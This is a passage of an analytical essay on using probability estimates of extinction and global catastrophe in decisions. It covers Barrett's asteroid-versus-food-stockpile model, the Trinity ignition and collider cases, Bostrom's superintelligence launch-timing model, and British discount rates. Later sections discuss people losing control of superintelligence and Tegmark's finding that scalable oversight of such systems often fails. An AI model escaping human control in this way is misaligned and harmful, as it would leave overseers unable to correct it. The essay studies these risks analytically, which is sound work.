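All this makes probability estimates more useful, but it also adds much more work. An analyst who leaves out one major disaster can get the answer for the others wrong, and a full list might be prohibitively difficult to compile, according to the American Economic Association's account. This problem mostly doesn't affect smaller programmes. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost about 40 billion dollars a year, well under 1 per cent of American national income, and a typical foundation grant is far smaller. A funder on that scale can reasonably compare programmes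 one at a time, as Barrett's model does for asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

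## A worked calculation for asteroids, comets and nuclear war

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) puts a dollar value on research into global catastrophic risk (GCR). It compares two protective measures, a programme to track and deflect asteroids and a year's supply of food for everyone on Earth, and calculates how much it would be worth paying to learn which is the better buy. The model covers global catastrophes, a broader category than extinction, but the same method would work for extinction alone.

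### Risk reduction per dollar

Most calculations of the value of information need a common unit for lives and money. Barrett thinks the usual figures for the value of a life may be inappropriate for a disaster on this scale, and notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from 10 billion dollars to infinity. The paper therefore ranks measures by cost-effectiveness alone. If p₀ is the annual probability of catastrophe with no new measure, pᵢ the probability with measure i, and cᵢ its cost, the score is

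(p₀ − pᵢ) / cᵢ.

The severity of the catastrophe drops out, as it does in the general formula for ranking causes, here because the model treats all global catastrophes as equally bad. The score can therefore show which measure is more cost-effective, but not whether either is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley could judge whether a measure was worth its cost because they assigned a monetary value to each life.

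Barrett assumes that the hazards are independent, so the total probability is

p(total) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

When the probabilities are as small as these, adding them up gives almost the same answer.

### The inputs

Barrett gives each hazard a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. For bright asteroids, Barrett starts with an impact rate of about once in 300,000 years for objects at least a kilometre across. Astronomers had already found about 85 per cent of these and none was a significant threat in the next century, so only the remaining 15 per cent count. Dark comets, or Damocloids, reflect so little light that telescopes may not detect them until they are on their way in. Their impact rate could be from zero to four times the basic asteroid rate. Barrett then allows for both figures being too high or too low by a factor of up to two. Barrett describes the range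 for nuclear war as an extremely simple estimate.

| Hazard | Lowest annual probability | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright asteroids | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Dark comets | 0 | 1 in 37,500 | 1 in 129,000 |
| Nuclear war | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,700 |

On these averages, nuclear war accounts for about 98 per cent of the total.

Tracking and redirection costs 7.5 billion dollars, or 250 million a year for 30 years. It removes between 10 and 90 per cent of the risk from bright asteroids and does nothing about the other two hazards. The food stockpile costs 1,800 billion dollars, enough to feed seven billion people for a year at 70 cents a day, which is roughly what the world's poorest people spend. It removes between 10 and 90 per cent of each of the three risks, since all of them could ruin harvests. A computer model then runs 10,000 times, each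 time drawing a value for every uncertain input and calculating each measure's score.

### Adding a hazard reverses the choice

| Hazards counted | Tracking: average reduction per dollar | Stockpile: average reduction per dollar | Which is better, and how often | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Stockpile, in 80% of runs | $2 billion |
| Asteroids and comets only | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Tracking, in 99.9% of runs | $400 million |

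A score of 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ means that a billion dollars lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. Counting nuclear war multiplies the food stockpile's score by about 45 but does not change the score for tracking. An agency responsible only for asteroids and comets would therefore choose tracking, while one responsible for all three hazards would choose the stockpile, even if they agreed on every number.

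This is good evidence against estimating hazards one at a time, but the model doesn't have to include every hazard. Nuclear war matters here because one of the measures would help people survive it. A hazard of the same size that neither measure reduced would not have changed the ranking. Pandemics could matter, since Barrett thinks stockpiles might help there too, but the example leaves them out.

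Based on these averages, the two measures are equally good value when the annual probability of nuclear war is about 1 in 7,600, and the stockpile is better value above that. Barrett's range implies about a one in six chance that the true probability is lower, so research on the probability of nuclear war could change the choice. So could research showing that the stockpile would remove less than about 18 per cent of the nuclear risk.

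Better knowledge of asteroid deflection would be worth nothing for this particular choice, because it could not change the result. NASA's DART spacecraft has since hit the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. According to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), the European mission Hera reached Dimorphos in November and photographed a crater the size of a stadium. Even if such missions proved that tracking and redirection would remove the full 90 per cent of the asteroid risk, the asteroid score would rise to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, still below the stockpile's.

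If nuclear war is left out, learning the exact value of any single input would still leave tracking ahead of the stockpile. The stockpile comes out ahead only when several inputs are extreme at once, which happens in few runs. This makes the figure of 400 million dollars surprising.

### Can research pay if the choice stays the same?

Barrett writes that research is generally most valuable when it has a good chance of changing the choice, but that it can have positive expected value even if it leaves the best option unchanged. This appears to contradict the theorem that information has no value to a chooser unless it might change what they do. The explanation must be in the derivation, which calculates the cost at which the funder would do just as well without the research.

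1. Before the research, the best measure costs c(b) and reduces the risk by R(b). Afterwards the best measure, which may be a different one, costs c(a) and reduces the risk by R(a).
2. Let w be the most the funder should pay for the research. At that price, the measure chosen afterwards, with the cost of the research added on, is exactly as cost-effective as the measure chosen before: R(b)/c(b) = R(a)/(c(a) + w).
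3. Rearranging gives w = c(b) × R(a)/R(b) − c(a). The value of the research is the average of w over everything it might find.

Suppose that the same measure is best before and after the research, at a fixed cost. Then w is positive whenever the research shows that the measure works better than expected. Say a funder expects tracking to remove 50 per cent of the asteroid risk, and a study is equally likely to put the figure at 30 or 70 per cent. If the study finds 70 per cent, w is 7.5 × 70/50 − 7.5, or 3 billion dollars. This is not a return on the study, because the funder would have bought the same programme without it, and the programme would have deflected the same asteroids. If the study finds 30 per cent, w is minus 3 billion dollars, so the average is zero, as it should be.

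This always happens, because the expectation before a study has to equal the average of the expectations the study might lead to. Research therefore can't be expected to make an option look better. So the claim that research can be worthwhile when the choice is certain to stay the same is mistaken, and this case is not an exception to the theorem.

This mistake is easy to make with ratios. The derivation begins with the average of a ratio, separates the numerator from the denominator, and later recombines them inside a single average. Barrett justifies this on the grounds that the operations are linear and the variables uncorrelated, but dividing by an uncertain quantity isn't linear. If the "before" and "after" figures in the example above were drawn separately, R(a)/R(b) could be 30/30, 30/70, 70/30 or 70/70. Those average about 1.19, not 1, so the formula would value the study at 1.4 billion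 dollars even though it changed nothing. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) had already warned health economists, in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, that averaging ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. They recommended dividing one average by the other.

#### Where the 400 million dollars comes from

The published results don't seem to contain that error. Barrett says the model puts the values sampled in each run directly into the formula. Because the costs are fixed, R(a) equals R(b) in any run where the best measure stays the same, and that run contributes zero. Applying the formula this way to the published ranges gives roughly $2 billion with nuclear war and a little under $400 million without it, close to Barrett's figures.

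In the case without nuclear war, the choice changes in 0.1 per cent of runs, or about ten of the 10,000. In those runs tracking performs unusually badly, the comet risk is high, and the stockpile does about a fifth better. In the formula, that advantage is worth about a fifth of the stockpile's cost, or nearly 400 billion dollars. Multiplying this by the 0.1 per cent chance gives an expected gain of about 400 million dollars.

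The value does come from changed decisions, as the theorem requires, but the amount is much harder to defend. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard method for health policy. Analysts first set a price for a unit of benefit. Britain's health service, for example, pays around 20,000 to 30,000 pounds for an extra year of life in good health. An option's net benefit is its health gain multiplied by that price, minus its cost, and the price stays the same whatever the research finds.

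Barrett's formula also uses an implicit price for risk reduction, which is what each unit costs under the previously favoured measure. In a run where tracking turns out to work badly, that price rises and the formula values the stockpile's benefits more highly, even though bad news about asteroid deflection doesn't make it more important to avoid a catastrophe.

The 400 million disappears if the price is fixed. On average, tracking costs about 26 billion dollars for each one-in-a-million cut in the annual probability. If nuclear war is left out, the stockpile is never worth buying at that price, because even with the most favourable value for every input it would reduce the risk by only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar, roughly a third of the average for tracking.

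Research would still be worth about 1.7 billion dollars at this price, but now because it might show that the funder should cancel tracking, which would only just break even. A funder willing to pay twelve times as much would buy tracking whatever the research showed, though it might then want research on the stockpile. The dollar value the paper puts on research therefore still depends on what preventing a catastrophe is worth.

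### Budgets

Barrett assumes that money is no constraint, and this affects the results more than the paper suggests. A funder with 7.5 billion dollars can't buy a stockpile costing 240 times as much, so it gains nothing from learning that the stockpile is slightly better value. Even if it could buy a 240th of the food and get a 240th of the protection, the 400 million dollars would fall to less than 2 million.

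If each measure must be funded in full or not at all, a funder rarely has to choose between them. With less than 1,800 billion dollars it can afford only tracking, and with 1,807.5 billion it can afford both. The ranking matters only if its budget is between those two figures.

Cost-effectiveness alone can also be a poor guide to what a funder should buy. With nuclear war included, the stockpile reduces the annual probability of catastrophe about 640 times as much as tracking does, on average. A rich government that chose tracking because it was a little better per dollar would save a lot of money but leave nearly all the danger in place. It would do better to follow Barrett's suggestion and fund the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is low enough. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) treats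 the choice as a knapsack problem, which involves finding the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. Research is then worth paying for only if it might change which measures are chosen.

### How far to trust the inputs

Barrett presents the numbers as an illustration and says that they leave out newer asteroid surveys. Some of the numbers are also close to the point where the ranking changes. The cost of tracking comes from the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), which described what the United States could do with 250 million dollars a year. The council expected to need that much for somewhat under a decade, not 30 years, and the money would have paid for surveys, research and a mission to test deflection on a single asteroid. If ten years of funding achieved what Barrett assumes, tracking would cost 2.5 billion dollars and narrowly beat the stockpile,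 even with nuclear war included. The council called cost estimates at such an early stage "notoriously unreliable" and didn't base its conclusions on them.

The cost estimate for the stockpile is just as rough. The 1,800 billion dollars covers food but not storage. But people could eat the food as it neared its expiry date, so much of the money would not be lost.

Barrett introduces the nuclear war figure as the probability of such a war, then uses it as the probability of a global catastrophe, a weakness that Baum found in many published estimates. If only a third of nuclear wars were severe enough to be global catastrophes, the average would fall to about 1 in 8,200 a year, below the threshold of 1 in 7,600, and tracking would come first.

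The model has a binary threshold, so an event either is a global catastrophe or doesn't count, but it is unclear how severe a catastrophe must be, and a war that killed a billion people might fall on either side. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, argues that even for asteroids, probably the best understood risk of all, what would happen to people after an impact is poorly understood. Baum also points out that an army could mistake an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The hazards would then not be independent, and tracking asteroids would prevent some nuclear wars, a benefit that Barrett's example leaves out. Barrett accepts that hazards interact and says a more detailed model could include some of the links. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* finds that most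 economic models still treat hazards as independent.

No single funder has reducing global catastrophic risk as its main aim. NASA, foundations, companies and individual researchers each control part of the money and have other uses for it. Barrett hopes that a credible comparison would still influence them, for example by persuading a government to move money between programmes. If it doesn't, the information would be worth 2 billion dollars only to a hypothetical decision-maker.

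Barrett's institute has an interest in the answer, since Baum has cited the value of information to explain why it is a think tank. But the paper's advice doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Barrett recommends starting with a shallow model of many hazards and measures, using only rough upper and lower limits, and then calculating which uncertainties are worth reducing. In this example, researchers would then study nuclear war and how well stored food would protect people from its effects before spending more on refining the asteroid estimates.

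## Deciding whether to run a risk at all

Tracking asteroids and storing food would reduce dangers that already exist. Other decisions are about whether to go ahead with an activity that creates a danger, such as an experiment, a weapons test or a new technology that could bring great benefits but might also kill everyone.

### The permission threshold

Let p be the probability that the activity causes extinction, B the benefit if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does, with both measured against not going ahead. The expected gain from going ahead is

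(1 − p) × B − p × L,

which is positive only when

p < B / (B + L).

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge while you and your two closest relatives are in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all three of you. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, each risks losing about 21 million minutes (L) to gain five (B), so the jump is worth it only if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 4 million. The passengers should refuse whether the chance is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, so they don't need a better estimate.

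Deciding whether to permit an activity requires knowing the level of the activity's own risk, because refusing permission removes all of it. A funder comparing programmes against an existing hazard needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, and often doesn't need the level. The total risk from every cause is irrelevant to both decisions if the other hazards are independent. In the decision about permission, those hazards reduce the chance of enjoying the benefit and the chance of having a future to lose in the same proportion, so they don't change the highest risk worth accepting.

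The threshold does rise if the activity would also protect people from other hazards. Suppose B is 1 and L is 999, so the threshold is 0.1 per cent. If success would also remove a background risk of 10 per cent, the threshold rises to (B + 0.1 × L) / (B + L), or about 10 per cent.

Estimates on the same side of the threshold lead to the same decision. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent, someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent should both refuse permission.

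### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

By 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, another leader of the Manhattan Project, and several physicists worked on it.

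Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the rate at which the reactions would release energy with the rate at which the hot air would lose it as radiation. Even with pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, they found that the losses always exceeded the gains, so a reaction would die out. Their report, LA-602, dates from 1946, the year after the Trinity test, but summarised earlier calculations. It remained classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The three physicists did not calculate a probability of extinction; they concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, but wanted more work done because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

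The famous probability comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Later accounts often change the number. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

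In the 1970s Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told a professor who had cited Buck's figure that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had sounded less certain soon after the war. Bethe (1946) called public concern about the question "very well taken", and Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed extremely unlikely.

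The evidence for the limit of three in a million is therefore weak. It rests on one writer's account of a conversation, published 14 years after the test, and the surviving calculation doesn't produce a number of that kind. Bethe's denial is good evidence about the physics, but it doesn't show what risk Compton would have accepted. Buck's article is inconsistent on that point, because it also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance" of ending humanity, which suggests a limit of zero.

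Taken literally, a limit of three in a million means that extinction would be about 333,000 times as bad as a successful bomb would be good. More than two billion people were alive in 1945, so the limit also means accepting about 7,000 expected deaths.

Whatever Compton's limit was, a different answer from the calculation might have stopped the project. Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it. The calculation was worth much less to Bethe, who said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute".

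### Particle colliders in court

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) examines lawsuits that sought to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Some physicists hoped it would make microscopic black holes, which they expected to evaporate at once. The plaintiffs feared that the black holes would survive and grow until they consumed the Earth.

When Johnson wrote, no court had ruled on whether the fear was reasonable. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, is immune from legal process in its host countries, and a federal court in Hawaii had dismissed a suit for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson wanted to prepare judges for a case that a court could hear. A plaintiff would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the activity until the court has heard the full case. Johnson argues that the usual analysis "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the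 planet.

The permission threshold is the highest probability of extinction at which a court should let the collider run, and it depends on how large a loss extinction would be. Suppose that a year of experiments is worth $1 billion more than it costs. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that Shulman and Thornley used, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $56 quadrillion, so the threshold is about 1 in 56 million. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger, the threshold falls to 1 in 56 billion. If a judge treats the loss as infinite, the threshold is zero. The court would then have to stop the collider at any probability above zero, so estimating the probability would be pointless. The same rule would forbid almost every other activity, since hardly any has a provably zero risk of causing extinction.

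Even if the loss is finite, a judge could hardly check whether the risk was above or below 1 in 56 million. The physicists' theory might imply a far smaller figure, but the judge also has to allow for the theory being wrong. If there were a 1 in 1 million chance that the safety argument was wrong, and a 1 in 10 chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 1 in 10 million, which is above the threshold.

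Johnson proposes that judges examine how a safety assessment might have gone wrong, including whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work was careless, and whether the people responsible were credulous, negligent or biased. Bias is a particular problem because every potential expert witness has a personal stake. A physicist may want to protect a career, and anyone who believes the plaintiffs has reason to fear for their life. These checks can show whether a court should rely on the probability it has been given, but they don't produce a new one.

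### Faster science and engineered viruses

Buck's article and the collider suits concern a single machine or test. Clancy (2024) applies similar reasoning to science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Clancy imagines a philanthropist who could make scientific institutions more productive. Faster science would make people healthier and richer sooner, but it might also let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner.

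Clancy's preferred estimate is that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year. With benefits that large, and if there were no danger of civilisation ending, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15 per cent of the population each year, or 12 million people out of 8 billion. Both the superforecasters and the specialists in the forecasting tournament expected far fewer deaths.

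When extinction is included, the result depends on whose forecast is right. Clancy calculates that the specialists' figures imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' figures. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures imply that the philanthropist should not speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the risk to outweigh the benefits on the superforecasters' figures.

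If the break-even value were inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 14,000 years on the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare would then support faster science on those figures and oppose it on the other forecast, so the choice of estimate would decide the matter. But someone who values the future at 50 years would support faster science on either forecast, and someone who values it at a million years would oppose it on either. How much the estimate matters therefore depends on how much one values the future, which a forecast can't determine.

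The relevant risk here is the risk that faster science adds. If terrorists will eventually gain the same abilities anyway, faster science makes the danger arrive sooner. That could still do great harm, because people might have used the extra time to develop defences, possibly with the help of AI.

### Extra income and longer lives

B depends partly on how much people value becoming richer. An extra 1,000 dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. The faster the value of extra consumption falls, the less people gain from growth and the less risk they should accept for it.

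The economist Charles Jones has studied this trade-off in two papers. The 2016 paper models a society that can direct its inventors towards ordinary technology or towards safety. As Clancy explains it, people in a richer society give up some growth for a better chance of survival, and they give up more if the value of extra consumption falls quickly. Health's rising share of research spending is consistent with this. In the 2024 paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports that the answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, and that the planner can tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

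A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that AI will either kill everyone or make everyone ten times richer, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person now consumes in a year. Suppose also that only people now alive count.

| When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to | Highest acceptable risk if people become ten times richer | Highest acceptable risk if they also live twice as long |
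|---|---|---|
| A half | 28% | 64% |
| A quarter | 13% | 57% |
| An eighth | 8% | 54% |

In the second row, making everyone a thousand times richer would raise the acceptable risk only from 13 to 14 per cent. Doubling the length of life has a much larger effect because the added years are worth about as much as the original ones, however little people care about extra consumption.

If AI brings only wealth, a government that thinks the risk is between 10 and 20 per cent should go ahead in the first row and refuse in the third. A better estimate of the risk would help it only in the second row.

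### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. People would gain an average of 1,360 years if the attempt to build it succeeded and lose 40 if it failed, so the attempt would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of failure was below 1,360/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

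Bostrom's general formula also allows life to become better or worse. Launching immediately raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when the risk is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

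The result of 97 per cent depends heavily on counting only people who are alive now. Suppose that future generations would add a million years of life for each person now living, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Extinction would then mean the loss of 1,000,040 years per person instead of 40, and the threshold would fall to about 0.14 per cent. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom says that the analysis leaves out this wider perspective and other important factors. He also cites his earlier argument that, from that perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

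The calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Later versions of the model account for this by valuing each extra year less as lives get longer, which makes waiting more attractive.

#### Now, later or never

Choosing between launching now and never launching hardly requires an estimate when the threshold is 97 per cent. Most of Bostrom's paper is instead about how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting lowers the risk of disaster, but some people who could have lived for centuries will die in the meantime.

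In the basic timing model, each person has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch. If safety research lowers the risk from AI at a rate of 10 per cent a year, waiting another year is worthwhile only while that risk is above about 19 per cent.

| Risk from launching today | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% |
| 50% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 90% | About 15 years | 19% |

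All three initial risks are below the 97 per cent threshold, so someone who had to launch now or never should launch in all three cases. If delay is possible, the estimate determines how long to wait. Bostrom also finds that launching earlier is better when safety progress is either very fast or very slow, because fast progress soon makes the technology safe, while with slow progress waiting barely reduces the risk.

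Assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of delay in the early years. At 1 in 40 a year, about 22 per cent of people would die within a decade. At Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 8 per cent would. With the lower death rate, it would be worth waiting for the risk to fall well below 19 per cent.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know the initial risk and gives equal probability to seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent. Safety tests provide evidence because a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80 per cent fails 80 per cent of the time. The average risk starts at 50 per cent. Leaving aside any safety progress between tests, one pass would lower it to about 20 per cent and one failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps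 failing. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. This is Baum's condition applied to AI.

For many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the models do not by themselves support a particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing.

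The people who decide may also have a higher risk threshold than humanity does. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. Safety research could therefore make extinction more likely. Suppose that humanity's threshold is 2 per cent and a company director's is 20 per cent. If the risk is 30 per cent, the director does not launch the AGI. If a new safety technique then cuts the risk to 10 per cent, the director launches it, and the chance of extinction from this launch rises from zero to 10 per cent.

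### Tegmark's proposal and the debate with Ball

The physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT have proposed that each AI company calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence, before building one (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). Tegmark hopes that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. The name overstates the wartime precedent, since the physicists' surviving report contains no such probability.

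A company that calculated the constant would still need to know what figure was too high. In a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, about banning superintelligence, Tegmark gave the limit for nuclear reactors as an example. He said a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor. He wanted AI companies to make a similar quantitative case to independent experts. Ball replied that safety regulation is more complicated in practice, and that such requirements are hard to write for a technology with so many uses.

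In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira suggested that the real disagreement might be about what would happen without further regulation, and asked both men for their p(doom). Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at "sub 1%, it's 0.01%". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90 per cent if people could keep releasing AI without safety standards. Shapira summarized these as 0.1 per cent against 90 per cent. Ball and Tegmark were estimating somewhat different events, since people could lose control of AI and survive, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

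These credences could explain the opposing policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing system would halve the risk but cause other harms as bad as a 1-percentage-point increase in it. The system would then be worthwhile if the risk without it were above 2 per cent. Neither man would have to change his mind about the system even if Ball's credence were ten times too low or Tegmark's ten times too high.

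But Ball has objections that don't depend on a low credence. He thinks a ban could give one officially approved group a monopoly on research. He thinks a licensing system could make tyranny substantially more likely, let threatened industries block useful technology, and could well make AI less safe. If he is right that licensing would make AI less safe, a higher risk would be no reason to adopt it. He also imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He expected the justices to vote nine to none that it was not, and the result didn't worry him, but he still wouldn't support the law.

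A person's policy position may also shape their estimate. Both men had taken public positions before Shapira asked the question, and Ball offered his figure without a calculation. Tegmark cited a calculation he had done with his students, which found that recursive scalable oversight, a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, failed 92 per cent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result supports a 90 per cent chance of disaster only if companies would release superintelligence without a better method of control. Ball's low figure relies partly on the opposite assumption, that the leading companies would hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Each estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how well companies behave without regulation, which is much of what the two men were debating.

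It would be more revealing to ask Tegmark and Ball what each would support if he had the other's credence than to ask which belief each formed first. The order in which people form their beliefs can't settle which one they based on the other. Tegmark's proposed ban would end once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for building it, so his policy is at least meant to respond to the evidence. Ball said that this kind of regulation has a high burden of proof, and that he might support requiring companies to give guarantees about their models, depending on the details. Neither gave a probability at which he would change sides.

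Tegmark also pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has talked about a risk of 15 to 25 per cent. Anthropic continues to build more capable models. Someone with that estimate could support Tegmark's ban, follow Bostrom and accept the risk for the sake of longer lives, or keep building because they believe rivals would otherwise do it less safely.

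## Discounting, saving and the overall chance of extinction

Most people can't noticeably change the chance of extinction, but they may still have a use for an estimate of it. Someone who pays into a pension at 35 gives up money now to have more at 65, and gains nothing if everyone is dead by then. An engineer planning a flood barrier to last a century has the same problem. Both need the total risk of extinction, because the benefit is lost whichever hazard causes it.

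### From an annual probability to a discount

If the probability of extinction is h each year, the chance that humanity survives t years is (1 − h)^t, so a benefit B due in t years has an expected value of B × (1 − h)^t. Economists reduce the value of later benefits by a discount rate, a percentage per year. When h is small, allowing for extinction is almost the same as adding h to the discount rate.

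The economist Nicholas Stern relied on this argument in the Stern Review (2006), a report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people just because they will be born later. He accepted discounting their welfare only because they might never exist, and he allowed 0.1 per cent a year for that. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 per cent, and its chance of extinction is about 9.5 per cent.

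If the risk of extinction is the only reason for discounting, a benefit of £100 due in 100 years is worth about £90 today at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and about £37 at 1 per cent. Published estimates of the total risk of extinction can be converted in the same way, if the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Annual probability | Value today of £100 due in 30 years | Value today of £100 due in 100 years |
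|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 1% by 2100 | 0.01% | £99.60 | £98.70 |
| Tournament specialists, 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | £97.70 | £92.40 |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | £97.00 | £90.50 |
| Ord, 1 in 6 over a century | 0.18% | £94.70 | £83.30 |
| Oxford conference, 19% by 2100 | 0.23% | £93.40 | £79.50 |
| For comparison | 1% | £74.00 | £36.60 |

Ord's figure is slightly too high for discounting because it includes catastrophes that leave people alive to receive the benefit. The timing of the risk can matter more than its size. If all of Ord's one in six fell within the next 20 years, £100 due in 30 years would be worth £83, compared with £95 if the risk were spread evenly over the century.

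### The Treasury's allowance for catastrophe

Civil servants in Britain appraise public spending using HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), whose rules on discounting the Treasury changed on 28 October 2026. The earlier formula was

discount rate = δ + L + μg.

Here δ is impatience, L is an allowance for catastrophic risk, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) calculated the discount rate as 0.5 + 1 + (1 × 2) = 3.5 per cent.

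The Treasury's L, set at 1 per cent a year, covered much more than extinction. It included disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project, and a small premium because public projects tend to bring the largest benefits when incomes are already high. If L had stood only for extinction, it would have meant a 63 per cent chance that humanity dies out within a century. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, found that L mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities". Because nobody knew how much of L was extinction risk, nobody could have updated it in response to a new estimate of that risk.

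Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1 per cent, but only as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. They would account for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits and leave out individual mortality. For rare disasters they subtracted half a percentage point from the rate, whereas an allowance for extinction adds to it, because people survive the disasters they have in mind. Survivors of an economic collapse would be poor and would badly need whatever earlier generations had saved, so the prospect of a collapse is a reason to save more.

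They also proposed a lower discount rate for projects, such as pandemic preparedness, that protect society in its worst periods. It would start at 1.5 per cent, against 3 per cent for ordinary projects, and both rates would fall for more distant benefits. On their schedule, £100 due in 100 years is worth about £34 today if it comes from a protective project and £8 if it comes from an ordinary one.

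The government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The new rate matches the total that he and Groom recommended, but that doesn't by itself show how the Treasury now interprets L.

Their method also shows roughly how precise a discount rate can be. With their preferred values, the formula gave a rate of 1.875 per cent for risk-free benefits. They compared this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, then recommended 2 per cent. That adjustment of 0.125 percentage points is larger than Stern's allowance for extinction.

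### What interest rates might reveal

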